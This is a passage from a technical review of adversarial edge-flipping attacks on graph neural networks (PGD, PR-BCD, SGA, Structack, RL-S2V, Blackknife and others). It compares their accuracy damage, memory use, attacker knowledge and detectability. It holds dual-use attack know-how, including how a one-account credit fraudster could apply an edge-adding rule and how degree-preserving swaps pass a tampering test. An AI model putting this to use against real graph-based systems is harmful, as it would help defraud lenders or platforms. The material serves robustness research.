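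Geisler and colleagues compared the losses on Cora-ML with a budget of 10 percent of the edges. The GCN's accuracy was 82.7 percent before the attack.

| Loss | Accuracy after greedy attack (%) | Accuracy after PGD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| MCE | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

In this test, changing the loss mattered much more than changing the search. Switching from cross-entropy to MCE doubled the greedy attack's damage. PGD was stronger than greedy search when both used cross-entropy, as Xu and colleagues found, but weaker when both used either of the new losses. Joint search can find combinations that greedy search misses, but the greedy attack with its best loss still beat PGD with its best loss.

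MCE does not help PGD because of the projection. Once a flip has pushed a node just over the decision boundary, MCE gives that flip no further reward, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from its strength. The strength falls until the node is classified correctly again, then the reward returns and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin still rewards the attacker when a node is barely misclassified, so PGD pushes the node farther past the boundary.

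### The memory limit

PGD stores a strength and computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. OGB-arXiv, a citation network from the Open Graph Benchmark, has 169,343 nodes, so its full adjacency matrix has about 2.87 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 115 GB at four bytes per entry. The benchmark is a collection of large datasets that also includes OGB-Products, a network of Amazon products, and Papers100M, another citation network.

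| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 32 MB | 0.3 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| OGB-Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack needs several times as much memory as the dense adjacency matrix alone, because it also stores gradients and intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues put the requirement at around 20 GB for Pubmed and extrapolate to about 1 TB for a PGD attack on OGB-arXiv. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, both PGD and FGA ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv.

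A GCN avoids the memory needed for a dense adjacency matrix by storing only the existing edges. An attacker who does the same gets gradients only for those edges, and so can only delete edges, although adding them is usually more effective. Storing each node pair once instead of twice halves the dense matrix's memory, but OGB-arXiv still needs 57 GB before any gradients.

### Searching one block at a time

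Very few strengths end up above zero, since they can add up to no more than the budget. Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), from Geisler and colleagues, therefore stores only a sample, or block, of b possible flips and treats every other strength as zero. It works as follows:

1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and set their strengths to almost zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these strengths and project them back to the budget, as in PGD.
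3. Discard the flips that the projection has reduced to zero. If these make up less than half the block, discard the weakest of the others too, until half the block is free.
4. Fill the free places with new random pairs and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop resampling, continue to optimize the final block, and round it to whole flips.

The extra memory is proportional to the block size b, whatever the size of the graph, but b has to be larger than the budget Δ. On OGB-arXiv, a block of 10 million pairs kept total memory at 4.3 GB. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and doesn't need a block larger than the budget.

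Geisler and colleagues ran 400 rounds of resampling and 100 of final optimization. On OGB-arXiv, the attack draws at most 4 billion of the 14 billion node pairs, or 28 percent. On OGB-Products, with the same block size, it draws at most 0.13 percent. The attack is therefore very unlikely to find the best edge flips, but good ones are enough, and a large graph has many that are nearly interchangeable.

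Sampling did not weaken the attack on Cora-ML. With 10 percent of the edges changed, the GCN's accuracy was 64.5 percent under PR-BCD, 66.2 percent under PGD, and 62.2 percent under GR-BCD, the strongest of the three. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but running the attack for more rounds partly made up for a small block.

### Accuracy lost on large graphs

OGB-Products, with 2.4 million nodes, is the largest graph on which Geisler and colleagues attacked all the test nodes together. Changing about 2 percent of its edges, more than a million flips, lowered a GCN's accuracy below 60 percent, roughly the level of a model that doesn't use the edges. The attacker knew the model's weights and the correct labels. The result shows that size alone doesn't protect a GNN in the worst case, but it is weak evidence of what someone with a few accounts could do.

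On small graphs, attacks that flip a low percentage of edges reduce accuracy less. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) reports the accuracy of a GCN on Cora under PR-BCD and under LR-BCD, a variant that also limits the flips at each node. The GCN's clean accuracy was 77.9 percent.

| Edges changed (%) | Accuracy after PR-BCD (%) | Accuracy after LR-BCD (%) |
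| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 70.5 | 74.9 |
| 10 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| 25 | 56.1 | 59.9 |

The limit at each node reduces the attack's damage by about three to four points, which is more than half of the damage at the 5 percent budget.

Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in graphs as large as Papers100M, which has 111 million nodes. An ordinary GCN becomes the bottleneck at this size because a huge number of nodes can lie within a few links of the target. So they attacked PPRGo, a GNN that takes a single weighted average over the nodes that random walks from the target visit most often. A closed-form formula updates these weights when the target's links change, so the attack doesn't have to recompute them for the whole graph.

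The attack succeeded on around 90 percent of targets with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, or about three or four flips for an average node, and used less than 3 GB of GPU memory. It drew 2,500 possible neighbors per round for 30 rounds, so it considered at most 75,000 of the 111 million nodes for each target. If one node in 10,000 would make a sufficiently harmful neighbor, a sample of that size would contain about seven.

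### Restricting the attack to a subgraph

An attacker with only one target can also save memory by leaving out the nodes that can't affect it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) does this with SGA, which uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack. With a two-layer surrogate, SGA first extracts the subgraph within two links of the target.

The most useful new neighbors are often outside the subgraph, so SGA also searches the rest of the graph. It takes the surrogate's second most probable class for the target, computes the gradient for linking the target to each node of that class, and keeps only the Δ best nodes. Then it repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient in the enlarged subgraph. If a flip links the target to an outside node, SGA also adds that node's neighbors, since they are now two links from the target.

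Li and colleagues also divide the surrogate's scores by 5 before softmax, because an overconfident surrogate can make the gradients vanish. In exact arithmetic, this can't change which edge SGA picks. SGA's loss is a difference between two log-probabilities, so dividing the scores by 5 divides every gradient by 5 and leaves their order the same. Any benefit must come from avoiding numerical errors when probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1.

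On Pubmed, SGA took 0.02 seconds per target and Nettack took 39.5 seconds. Li and colleagues allowed as many edge flips as the target had links and retrained the victim GCN afterwards. The GCN then classified 2.0 percent of the targets correctly after SGA and 3.4 percent after Nettack, down from 86.5 percent.

They also attacked Reddit, a graph of online discussions with 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges, which was too large for them to run Nettack on. SGA took 12 seconds per target and needed 14 MB to store the subgraph. It lowered the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 93.6 to 5.4 percent, while DICE lowered it only to 88.2 percent. But Reddit nodes have almost 100 links on average, so a typical target received about 100 flips. Influencer attacks left the GCN's accuracy at 83.6 percent.

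SGA's restrictions make it weaker than PR-BCD when few flips are allowed. Geisler and colleagues compared the two on OGB-arXiv with fixed weights and a budget of a quarter of the target's links. Against a GCN, PR-BCD succeeded on 92 percent of targets and SGA on 58 percent. Part of that gap arises because PR-BCD attacked the GCN directly, while SGA used its surrogate. When the victim was a linear model like the surrogate, the gap narrowed, with PR-BCD succeeding on 91 percent of targets and SGA on 83 percent.

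The subgraph also becomes large when the graph is dense or the model has more layers. On OGB-Products, Geisler and colleagues found that SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory for a three-layer model and typically more than 32 GB for a four-layer one.

*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) restricts its candidates even further, to nodes already near its targets. It can do so because it injects new nodes and doesn't have to find harmful partners among the existing ones.

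### Joint search for poisoning attacks

All the PGD and PR-BCD results above assume fixed weights. To attack a model that retrains, Xu and colleagues alternate between training the model for a few steps on the partly flipped graph and updating the strengths. On the retrained GCN, this min-max attack with cross-entropy produced a misclassification rate of 30.8 percent on Cora and 37.5 percent on Citeseer, compared with 29.6 and 39.7 percent for Meta-Self. They caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because poor retrained weights could raise the error on their own.

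Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, designed a faster alternative to Metattack called the Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA). Instead of repeating a full training run for every flip, DGA trains a surrogate once on the clean graph and estimates the effect of poisoning from a single further training step:

θ̂ = θ − α ∇_θ ℓ_train(θ, P),

where P holds an adjustable score for every possible edge. In each round, DGA samples a few edges per node from P, takes this step on the sampled graph, and adjusts P to increase the error of the model with weights θ̂. The single step captures only the immediate effect of an edge on training.

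DGA applies the budget only after optimization, so the same optimization can be reused for every budget. It compares P with the original graph, samples Δ edge flips, favoring the largest differences, repeats the sampling several times, and keeps the most damaging result. Liu and colleagues report that DGA did nearly as much damage as the best earlier attacks with a sixth of the training time and an eleventh of the GPU memory.

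They also describe DGA as easy to adapt to large graphs, but P still has an entry for every pair of nodes. On OGB-arXiv, it would take up the same 115 GB as the full adjacency matrix. DGA therefore reduces the resources needed to simulate training, but its memory use still grows quadratically with the number of nodes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) addresses this problem by combining PR-BCD's blocks with Meta-PGD's meta-gradients.

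Recent work still uses blocks to make these attacks scale. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PR-BCD to multigraphs, in which two nodes can share several edges, as when one account makes many payments to another. The attack rewires edges by changing the nodes they connect, so a full search would need a number for every edge-node pair. The adapted attack instead samples some of the edges and, for each one, some of the possible nodes. This block stays the same size however large the graph is, provided that the block holds at least as many edges as the budget allows the attacker to rewire.

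## Attacks that use simple rules or little knowledge of the model

PGD, PR-BCD and SGA all use the gradients of a trained model to choose which edges to flip. An attacker can instead follow a fixed rule without a model, such as linking nodes of different classes or linking nodes that have few neighbors. These rules take almost no computation, so an attack that takes much more should clearly outperform them. Other attackers train a model, but they see only a small part of the graph or learn about the victim model only from its predictions.

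### DICE

DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016), by Waniek and colleagues, introduced it as a way for a group of people to hide from software that detects communities in a social network. In each round of b changes, the group deletes d random links between its members and then adds b − d links between random members and random outsiders. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists DICE's main advantage as needing no knowledge of the whole network. The members only have to know who belongs to the group.

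In attacks on node classification, DICE uses classes in place of the community, deleting edges within a class and adding edges between classes. The attacker therefore needs to know the class of every node it might pick, including the test nodes whose classes the victim model is meant to predict.

Knowing the labels gives DICE only a small advantage over linking nodes at random. In a graph with seven classes of equal size, six out of seven random pairs of nodes already belong to different classes. With two equal classes, only half do, but DICE usually uses about half its budget on deletions, so it adds about as many inter-class edges as random linking would. In *Structack*'s tests, where each attack could change 5 percent of the edges, DICE lowered a GCN's accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.6 points more than random additions did.

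### Structack

Structack needs only the adjacency matrix, without labels, features or a model, and it adds edges but never removes them. Hussain and colleagues based it on two experiments in which they increased the number of edges in five graphs by 5 percent and then trained a GCN on each modified graph.

In the first experiment, they sorted the nodes into ten equal groups by number of links. For each pair of groups, they added edges between random nodes in one and random nodes in the other. Accuracy fell most when the nodes in both groups had few links and least when they had many. Part of the reason is that a GCN gives more weight to neighbors with few links. A node with few links also has fewer original neighbors to outweigh the new one. Every added edge has both effects at both ends, so the experiment can't separate them.

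The second experiment varied the distance between the nodes being connected, measured as the number of edges on the shortest path between them. To add each edge, Hussain and colleagues picked a random node, sorted all the others into ten groups by their distance from it, and connected it to a random member of one group. Edges to distant nodes did more damage than edges to nearby ones. Nodes in the same community tend to be close together and to share a class, so an attacker can use distance as a rough substitute for labels.

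Structack combines the two findings. With a budget of k edges, it works as follows:

1. Find the 2k nodes with the fewest links, or with the lowest score on another measure of how central a node is.
2. Put the k lowest-scoring nodes in one set and the other k in a second set.
3. Pair each node in the first set with one in the second so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible. Similarity can be closeness in the graph, for example.
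4. Add an edge between the nodes in each pair.

Step 3 chooses the pairing with the greatest total distance, so it can leave the most distant pair unlinked. Suppose the first set contains a and b and the second contains c and d. The distances are 6 for a–c, 5 for a–d, 5 for b–c and 2 for b–d. Linking a to c leaves b to link to d, for a total distance of 8. Structack links a to d and b to c because their total is 10.

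The procedure assumes that the graph has at least 2k nodes. On Polblogs, a budget of 5 percent of the edges is 835 edges, which would require 1,670 different nodes, but the graph has only 1,222. To use its whole budget, the attack must add more than one edge to some nodes.

Hussain and colleagues tried 24 combinations of centrality and similarity measures and found no significant difference among the best seven. Which nodes were chosen mattered more than how they were paired. Selecting nodes with few links and pairing them at random did better than half of the other combinations.

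The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph. The version of Structack shown selects nodes by their number of edges and uses communities to decide which nodes to pair. It divides the graph into communities and treats two nodes as similar if their communities share many edges. Min-max is the version of PGD that alternates between attacking and retraining.

| Attack | Citeseer (%) | Cora (%) | Cora-ML (%) | Polblogs (%) | Pubmed (%) |
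| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random additions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | Did not finish |
| Min-max | 69.0 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Structack | 71.9 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 84.8 |

Hussain and colleagues call Structack comparable to the gradient attacks on most graphs. That is a fair description of the results on Cora-ML and Polblogs, but on Citeseer Structack had no effect, while PGD lowered accuracy by 8 points, and on Pubmed even DICE did more damage.

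Metattack was also unusually weak in this comparison. It lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by 5.1 points, whereas Zügner and Günnemann, Liu and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues all found a drop of about 8 or 9 points with the same budget. Structack's 5.0-point drop looks less impressive beside those results, but it is still large for an attack that uses only the links between nodes.

The difference in running time and memory is much larger. This version of Structack took 6 seconds on Cora-ML, compared with 22 minutes for Metattack. On Pubmed, it took under two minutes and 0.9 GB of memory, while PGD took 26 hours and 20 GB, partly because it didn't fit on the graphics card and had to run on an ordinary processor. Metattack was still running on Pubmed after three weeks.

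Some other versions of Structack are much slower. Betweenness, a centrality measure that counts the shortest paths through a node, took 325 minutes to compute on Pubmed. Pairing time also grows with the cube of the budget, so a budget ten times larger makes pairing take about a thousand times as long. That would be a serious obstacle on a graph like OGB-arXiv, where a 5 percent budget is about 58,000 edges.

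### L1D-RND

Ngo and colleagues designed L1D-RND as a naive baseline for targeted attacks. It uses link counts and features but no labels, gradients or surrogate model. For each flip, it randomly chooses whether to add or delete an edge.

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of the nodes that have no link to the target and links the target to the one with the most links.
- To delete an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbors and gives each a score, which is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the features of that neighbor and of the nodes linked to it. It then removes the target's link to the neighbor with the highest score.

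Sampling keeps the attack from linking every target to the same hub (a node with very many links). The deletion rule never removes an edge that the attack has just added.

Ngo and colleagues offer two reasons why such a simple attack can work, especially against defended models. First, they argue that its choices are only partly random, since a hub collects information from many neighbors and passes it on to the target, and the L1 score approximates how much a neighbor contributes to the averages around it. Second, defenses are designed for carefully optimized attacks and may miss simpler changes.

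The evidence for the first reason is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. L1D-RND beat fully random edge changes in 84 percent of settings, by an average of 5.15 percent. Versions that only added or only deleted edges also beat random changes consistently, and the add-only version was the best in many settings. These results show that the rules help, but the ablation doesn't test the second reason, which Ngo and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

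The preference for hubs is also the opposite of Structack's rule. It looks like a mistake against a standard GCN, because a hub has very little weight in the target's average. The deletion rule has a similar problem, since neighbors with many links tend to get the highest L1 scores. This fits the benchmark results, in which L1D-RND was the weakest of seven attacks on undefended models of homophilous graphs, though it was the strongest against a defense called GRAND.

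L1D-RND's clearest advantage is speed. On OGB-arXiv it took 0.13 seconds to choose one flip, while Nettack took about 21 minutes, not counting the time to train its surrogate.

### Learning from the victim's predictions

An attacker who can query the victim model can learn from its predictions instead of relying on a rule of thumb. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, introduced RL-S2V, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to high rewards. The attack requires only the victim's predicted class, without its confidence.

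An attempt starts with the original graph and a target node. At each step, the attacker changes one edge, and after a fixed number of changes it queries the victim. The reward is +1 if the victim now misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. RL-S2V learns a function Q(s, e) that estimates the final reward for changing edge e when the graph is in state s. The estimates should satisfy

Q(s, e) = r + max_{e′} Q(s′, e′),

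where s′ is the graph after the change and r is the immediate reward, which is zero until the last step. A change is therefore as good as the best change that can follow it, and this lets the attacker credit an early change for an error that appears only at the end.

Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of an edge separately:

Q₁(s, u) = max_v Q₂(s, u, v).

The attacker picks the node u with the highest Q₁ value and then the partner v with the highest Q₂ value. On Cora, this means scoring about 5,400 nodes per step instead of 3.67 million pairs. Q₁ and Q₂ are graph neural networks shared across all targets, so the attacker can apply what it learned on some nodes to others.

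RL-S2V can add or delete edges, but in the node-classification experiment it could only delete one edge within two links of the target. Dai and colleagues attacked a GCN whose weights were fixed, using three citation networks and Finance, a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes. The table gives the GCN's accuracy on the test nodes. The genetic algorithm combines and mutates candidate changes and needs access to the GCN's confidence in its predictions. Exhaustive search tries every permitted deletion, so no attack under the same limit can do better.

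| Attack | Citeseer (%) | Cora (%) | Pubmed (%) | Finance (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Gradient | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V came within one point of the limit on every graph, without using gradients or confidence scores. The test is limited, though, because the only options are the few edges around a target, and an attacker who can query the victim could try them all. The experiment also leaves out edge additions. In Chen, Li and colleagues' exhaustive search, additions could change far more predictions than deletions could.

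A second test is more informative because the attacker had to choose deletions for 500 new nodes without querying the victim model about them. On Cora, RL-S2V lowered accuracy on these nodes from 80.2 to 75.0 percent, while random deletion lowered it to 78.4 percent and exhaustive search to 70.8 percent. RL-S2V therefore caused a little over half of the possible drop in accuracy using only what it had learned from other nodes.

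### Strict rewiring with ReWatt

ReWatt, the attack that Ma and colleagues built around strict rewiring, keeps the number of edges in the graph fixed, whereas RL-S2V can change it. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) places the two attacks in the same line of work, but ReWatt learns a policy for choosing actions directly, while RL-S2V learns a score for each action.

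Each action replaces the link between nodes v₁ and v₂ with one between v₁ and a node v₃ that is within two links of v₁. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), this makes the attack harder to detect because it tends to preserve the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its links and the number of links each node has.

Ma and colleagues built ReWatt to attack whole-graph classifiers, which assign one class to an entire graph, and tested it on three collections of social-network graphs. It did much more damage than the same number of random rewirings. Removing the two-link limit made the attack even stronger.

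None of these results measures ReWatt's effect on node classification. The two-link limit would probably weaken the attack more there, at least under homophily, because it forces the attacker to connect v₁ to nearby nodes. Those nodes are likely to share v₁'s class, and linking nearby nodes did the least damage in Structack's distance experiment. ReWatt is also an evasion attack, and *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) considers it ill-suited to poisoning.

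### Blackknife

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies strict rewiring to node classification on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and edges. In the IMDB graph, for example, movies link to actors and directors, and the model predicts each movie's genre. For every edge it deletes, the attack adds one of the same relation type, so it can replace an actor with another actor but not with a director.

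The pairing preserves the target's total number of links and its number of links of each type. A movie with three actors and one director still has the same number of each after the attack. The link counts of other nodes do change, since the removed actor loses a link and the new one gains a link.

Blackknife is an evasion attack that never uses the victim model's outputs. For each target, the attacker sees the target's links but not its neighbors' other links. The attacker also knows the target's true label, the features of the target and its neighbors, and the features of a limited set of possible new neighbors.

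To get gradients from so little information, Blackknife pools the visible links of all its targets and trains one surrogate on them. It gives each possible deletion and addition a strength between 0 and 1, as PGD does, and adjusts the strengths to lower the target's margin in the surrogate. It then picks the strongest deletions and matches each with an addition of the same type. Two other loss terms favor new neighbors with features similar to those of the old ones and changes that produce a graph a separate classifier can't distinguish from a clean one.

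Gao and colleagues attacked 10 percent of the nodes of the main type in each of three graphs. ACM is a graph of papers and DBLP is a graph of authors, and the papers and authors are classified by research area. Blackknife could make up to three swaps per target, while the other published attacks could make six single edge flips. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified targets that each attack made the HGT model misclassify. The figures for random rewiring are Blackknife's results minus the reported differences.

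| Graph | Random rewiring | RL-S2V | HGAttack | GHAttack | Blackknife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM | 31.8 | 9.8 | 40.8 | 23.5 | 84.3 |
| DBLP | 41.0 | 47.7 | 32.0 | 59.2 | 69.0 |
| IMDB | 38.8 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 50.2 | 63.0 |

Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons across five victim models and budgets of one to three swaps. Three of the four exceptions involved SeHGNN on ACM, where, with three swaps, Blackknife succeeded on 75.5 percent of targets and HGAttack on 95.2 percent. Blackknife also had the highest average success rate in all nine tests against defenses.

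The published attacks compared with Blackknife are not very strong. Random rewiring beat at least one of them on every graph, and two of the three on IMDB. This may be partly because three swaps are a large change for many targets, since a node with three links can lose all its original neighbors. Random rewiring is therefore the more useful comparison, and Blackknife beat it by 24 to 53 points.

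The results also show that harmful new neighbors needn't look unusual. For each target, Gao and colleagues chose new neighbors only from the 5 percent of nodes of each type whose features were closest to those of its existing neighbors.

### What each attacker must know

The next table compares what the node-classification attacks need and includes Metattack as an example of a gray-box gradient attack. ReWatt, like RL-S2V, learns from the victim model's responses, but it targets models that classify whole graphs.

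| Attack | Structure | Features | True labels | Victim's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICE | Links within each class | None | Every node it may pick | None |
| Structack | Whole graph | None | None | None |
| L1D-RND | Link counts and links around the target | Target's neighbors and their neighbors | None | None |
| RL-S2V | Links around each target | Nodes around each target | Targets used for learning | Predicted classes |
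| Blackknife | Each target's own links | Targets, neighbors and possible new neighbors | All targets | None |
| Metattack | Whole graph | All nodes | Training nodes | None |

The label "black-box" doesn't reliably indicate how easy an attack would be in practice. Structack needs no information about the model, but it needs a map of the whole network, which usually only the site's operator has. Blackknife needs very little of the network but must know the true labels of a whole batch of targets to train its surrogate model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use when the attacker can observe only a few targets.

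A credit fraudster with one account could most easily use L1D-RND's rule for adding edges, which requires only a site that shows how many connections each user has. RL-S2V would be harder to use, because the fraudster would have to change links and wait for the lender's decision many times before the attack learned anything.

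## Whether the changes would be noticed, and whether they change the right answer

Researchers limit attackers to a budget of edge flips partly because they assume that nobody will notice a small change. A person can check that assumption for an altered photograph by looking at it, and can also confirm that it still shows the same object. Nobody can check either by looking at a graph of thousands of nodes, so a few flips may be easy to detect by other means, and they may even change which classification is correct.

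### Small for the graph, large for the node

Nettack's rule of links plus two allows four flips for a node on Cora-ML with two links. Four flips amount to 0.05 percent of the graph's 7,981 edges, but they are enough to replace both of the node's links with two others, which leaves it with the same number of links and none of its original neighbors. The attacker could also keep both neighbors and add four more, outnumbering the originals two to one. The same four flips would hardly matter among nodes with hundreds of links each.

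Budgets for global attacks leave even more room. Five percent of Cora-ML's edges is 399 flips, enough to replace both neighbors of 99 such nodes. The figure of 798 flips that Gosch and colleagues give in their study of adversarial training appears to count every edge twice. The limit they add at each node u is

Σᵥ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δᵤ.

Attacks on a single node already limited how many links could be changed at each node. LR-BCD, a variant of PR-BCD, was the first attack to combine these limits with an overall budget while attacking many nodes together. Each flip, which adds or removes a link, counts toward the limits of both nodes it involves. If the limit were half of a node's links, rounded down, the attacker could make one flip at a node with two links and none at a node with one. The attacker then couldn't connect any target to a node with one link, although such nodes are among the most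 harmful new neighbors in an attack on a GCN.

### Testing the link counts

Zügner and colleagues also doubted that a budget alone would keep an altered graph realistic, so Nettack checks the distribution of link counts before it accepts a flip. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^(−α). Nettack estimates the exponent from the n nodes that have at least d_min links:

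α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)).

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the two lists of link counts pooled together. For each list it then computes the log-likelihood l, which measures how well the fitted power law accounts for the counts. If both graphs follow the same power law, a single exponent should fit the pooled list almost as well as two separate exponents fit the two lists. The test statistic is the gap between them,

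Λ = 2 l(original) + 2 l(altered) − 2 l(pooled),

and Nettack allows a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

That threshold is extremely low. A conventional test at the 5 percent level would flag a graph only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather investigate many untampered graphs than miss a manipulated one, so they set the critical p-value at 0.95. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95 percent of the time, but an attacked graph can pass because it starts as a copy of the original, for which Λ is exactly 0, and a few flips change Λ only slightly.

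The test also ignores most of the graph. Λ depends only on n and on the sum of the logarithms of the link counts, so the test misses changes that offset each other in that sum. If one node goes from two links to four and another goes from eight to four, Λ stays at 0. Λ also doesn't depend on which nodes an edge connects. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, by Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), shows how far an attacker could exploit this. An attacker can replace an edge i–j between two nodes of one class and an edge u–v between two nodes of another with i–v and u–j. Every node keeps its number of links, so Λ doesn't change, but two edges that were within classes now run between them. With 399 flips, an attacker could make 99 such swaps on Cora-ML and lower its homophily ratio by about 0.025. Repeating the swap often enough would turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous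 one.

If i has as many links as u, and j as many as v, the swap also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with similar link counts. The developers of SGA had proposed measuring how noticeable an attack is by how much it changes assortativity.

In practice, the test barely hinders attacks. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on Citeseer with and without the test, found no significant difference in the damage, and concluded that attacks should always respect it. A defender who monitors only the link counts therefore gets little protection.

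### Ordinary positions, unusual classes

Zügner and Günnemann also checked whether the edges Metattack added to Cora-ML differed from the rest of the graph. They examined the length of the shortest path between the two nodes before the attack linked them, the edge's betweenness centrality (how many shortest paths run along it), and how many links each node had. The attack slightly favored distant nodes and nodes with few links, but they found no other distinguishing pattern in these measures.

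Liu and colleagues, who derived the preference of gradient attacks for inter-class edges, instead call the added edges an easily observable pattern, because they lower homophily. If all Δ flips add inter-class edges to a graph with |E| edges, the homophily ratio falls from h to

h · |E| / (|E| + Δ).

With a budget of 5 percent, the ratio falls by about a twentieth. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the SMMP surrogate, it fell from 0.744 to 0.702 on Cora and from 0.587 to 0.549 on Citeseer. Both drops are slightly larger than the formula allows, and the starting values are well below the 0.81 and 0.74 that Zhu and colleagues reported for these graphs, so Liu and colleagues may have counted edges differently. Comparisons within Liu and colleagues' results should still be sound.

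Both findings can hold because homophily depends on class labels, while path length, centrality and link counts do not. For example, about 71 percent of Metattack's flips add edges between nodes of different classes. If Cora-ML started with a homophily ratio of 0.80, a 5 percent budget of flips in these proportions would lower it to about 0.77.

The path-length result is also weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. Zügner and Günnemann compared the pairs that Metattack linked with all pairs of nodes, so it shows only that the attack's pairs are about as far apart as random ones. Papers that cite each other often share neighbors, so they would be close together even without the direct link. A defender could therefore look for edges whose endpoints have no other short path between them.

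A drop in homophily is harder to notice than to compute. In a poisoning attack, the defender never saw the clean graph, so they have no earlier ratio for comparison. The defender also knows few labels. If 10 percent of Cora's nodes have labels, only about 1 percent of its edges, some 54, have labels at both ends. An estimate of the homophily ratio h from so few edges has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the drop Liu and colleagues measured. Predicted labels would cover every edge, but a model trained on the poisoned graph produces worse predictions. A defender can more easily inspect the features at the two ends of each edge, as edge filters do.

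### The cost of preserving homophily

Liu and colleagues designed a loss that lets an attacker limit the drop. The attacker chooses ε, the largest acceptable fall in homophily as a share of its original value. After t flips, the share of this allowance already used is

r = (h − hₜ) / (εh),

where h is the original homophily ratio and hₜ the current one. The attack then chooses its next flip to reduce

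(1 − r)² ℓ_atk + r² ℓ_hom.

Here ℓ_atk is the surrogate's average probability for each node's assigned class, which the attacker wants to lower, and ℓ_hom is the squared change in the share of edges that connect nodes of the same class. At the start, r is 0 and only ℓ_atk counts. Halfway through the allowance, both terms have a weight of 0.25. At r = 0.9, the weight is 0.01 for ℓ_atk and 0.81 for ℓ_hom, so the attack mostly restores homophily, for example by adding edges within a class.

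The table shows the homophily ratio after the attack and the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph.

| Limit ε | Cora, homophily | Cora, accuracy (%) | Citeseer, homophily | Citeseer, accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean graph | 0.744 | 81.7 | 0.587 | 69.9 |
| No limit | 0.702 | 68.7 | 0.549 | 55.7 |
| 4% | 0.712 | 70.8 | 0.560 | 58.0 |
| 3% | 0.716 | 71.7 | 0.564 | 58.9 |
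| 2% | 0.721 | 72.6 | 0.567 | 60.7 |
| 1% | 0.727 | 72.9 | 0.569 | 61.4 |

With ε at 1 percent, the drop in homophily on Cora is 60 percent smaller than without a limit. The attack keeps 68 percent of its damage against the GCN, 60 percent against GAT and 73 percent against GraphSAGE. On Citeseer, it keeps between 60 and 70 percent. These losses of 27 to 40 percent are substantial, although Liu and colleagues describe them as a small fraction of the attack's performance. Even so, the restricted attack did more damage to the GCN on Cora than ordinary Metattack, which left the GCN with 75.8 percent accuracy.

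The drop in homophily can exceed the limit ε. With ε at 1 percent, homophily on Cora fell by 2.3 percent of its original value. One likely reason is that the attack computes homophily partly from predicted labels, while the table uses the true ones. The formula also discourages large drops but doesn't rule them out.

### When new edges change the right answer

An attack that passes every test for stealth can still change which answer is right. A GNN uses links as evidence about a node's class. If an attacker changes enough of them, the evidence may favor a different class, and the model is then right to change its prediction. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, by Gosch and colleagues, argues that standard attack budgets allow many such changes, and that studies then count the model's correct response as a failure.

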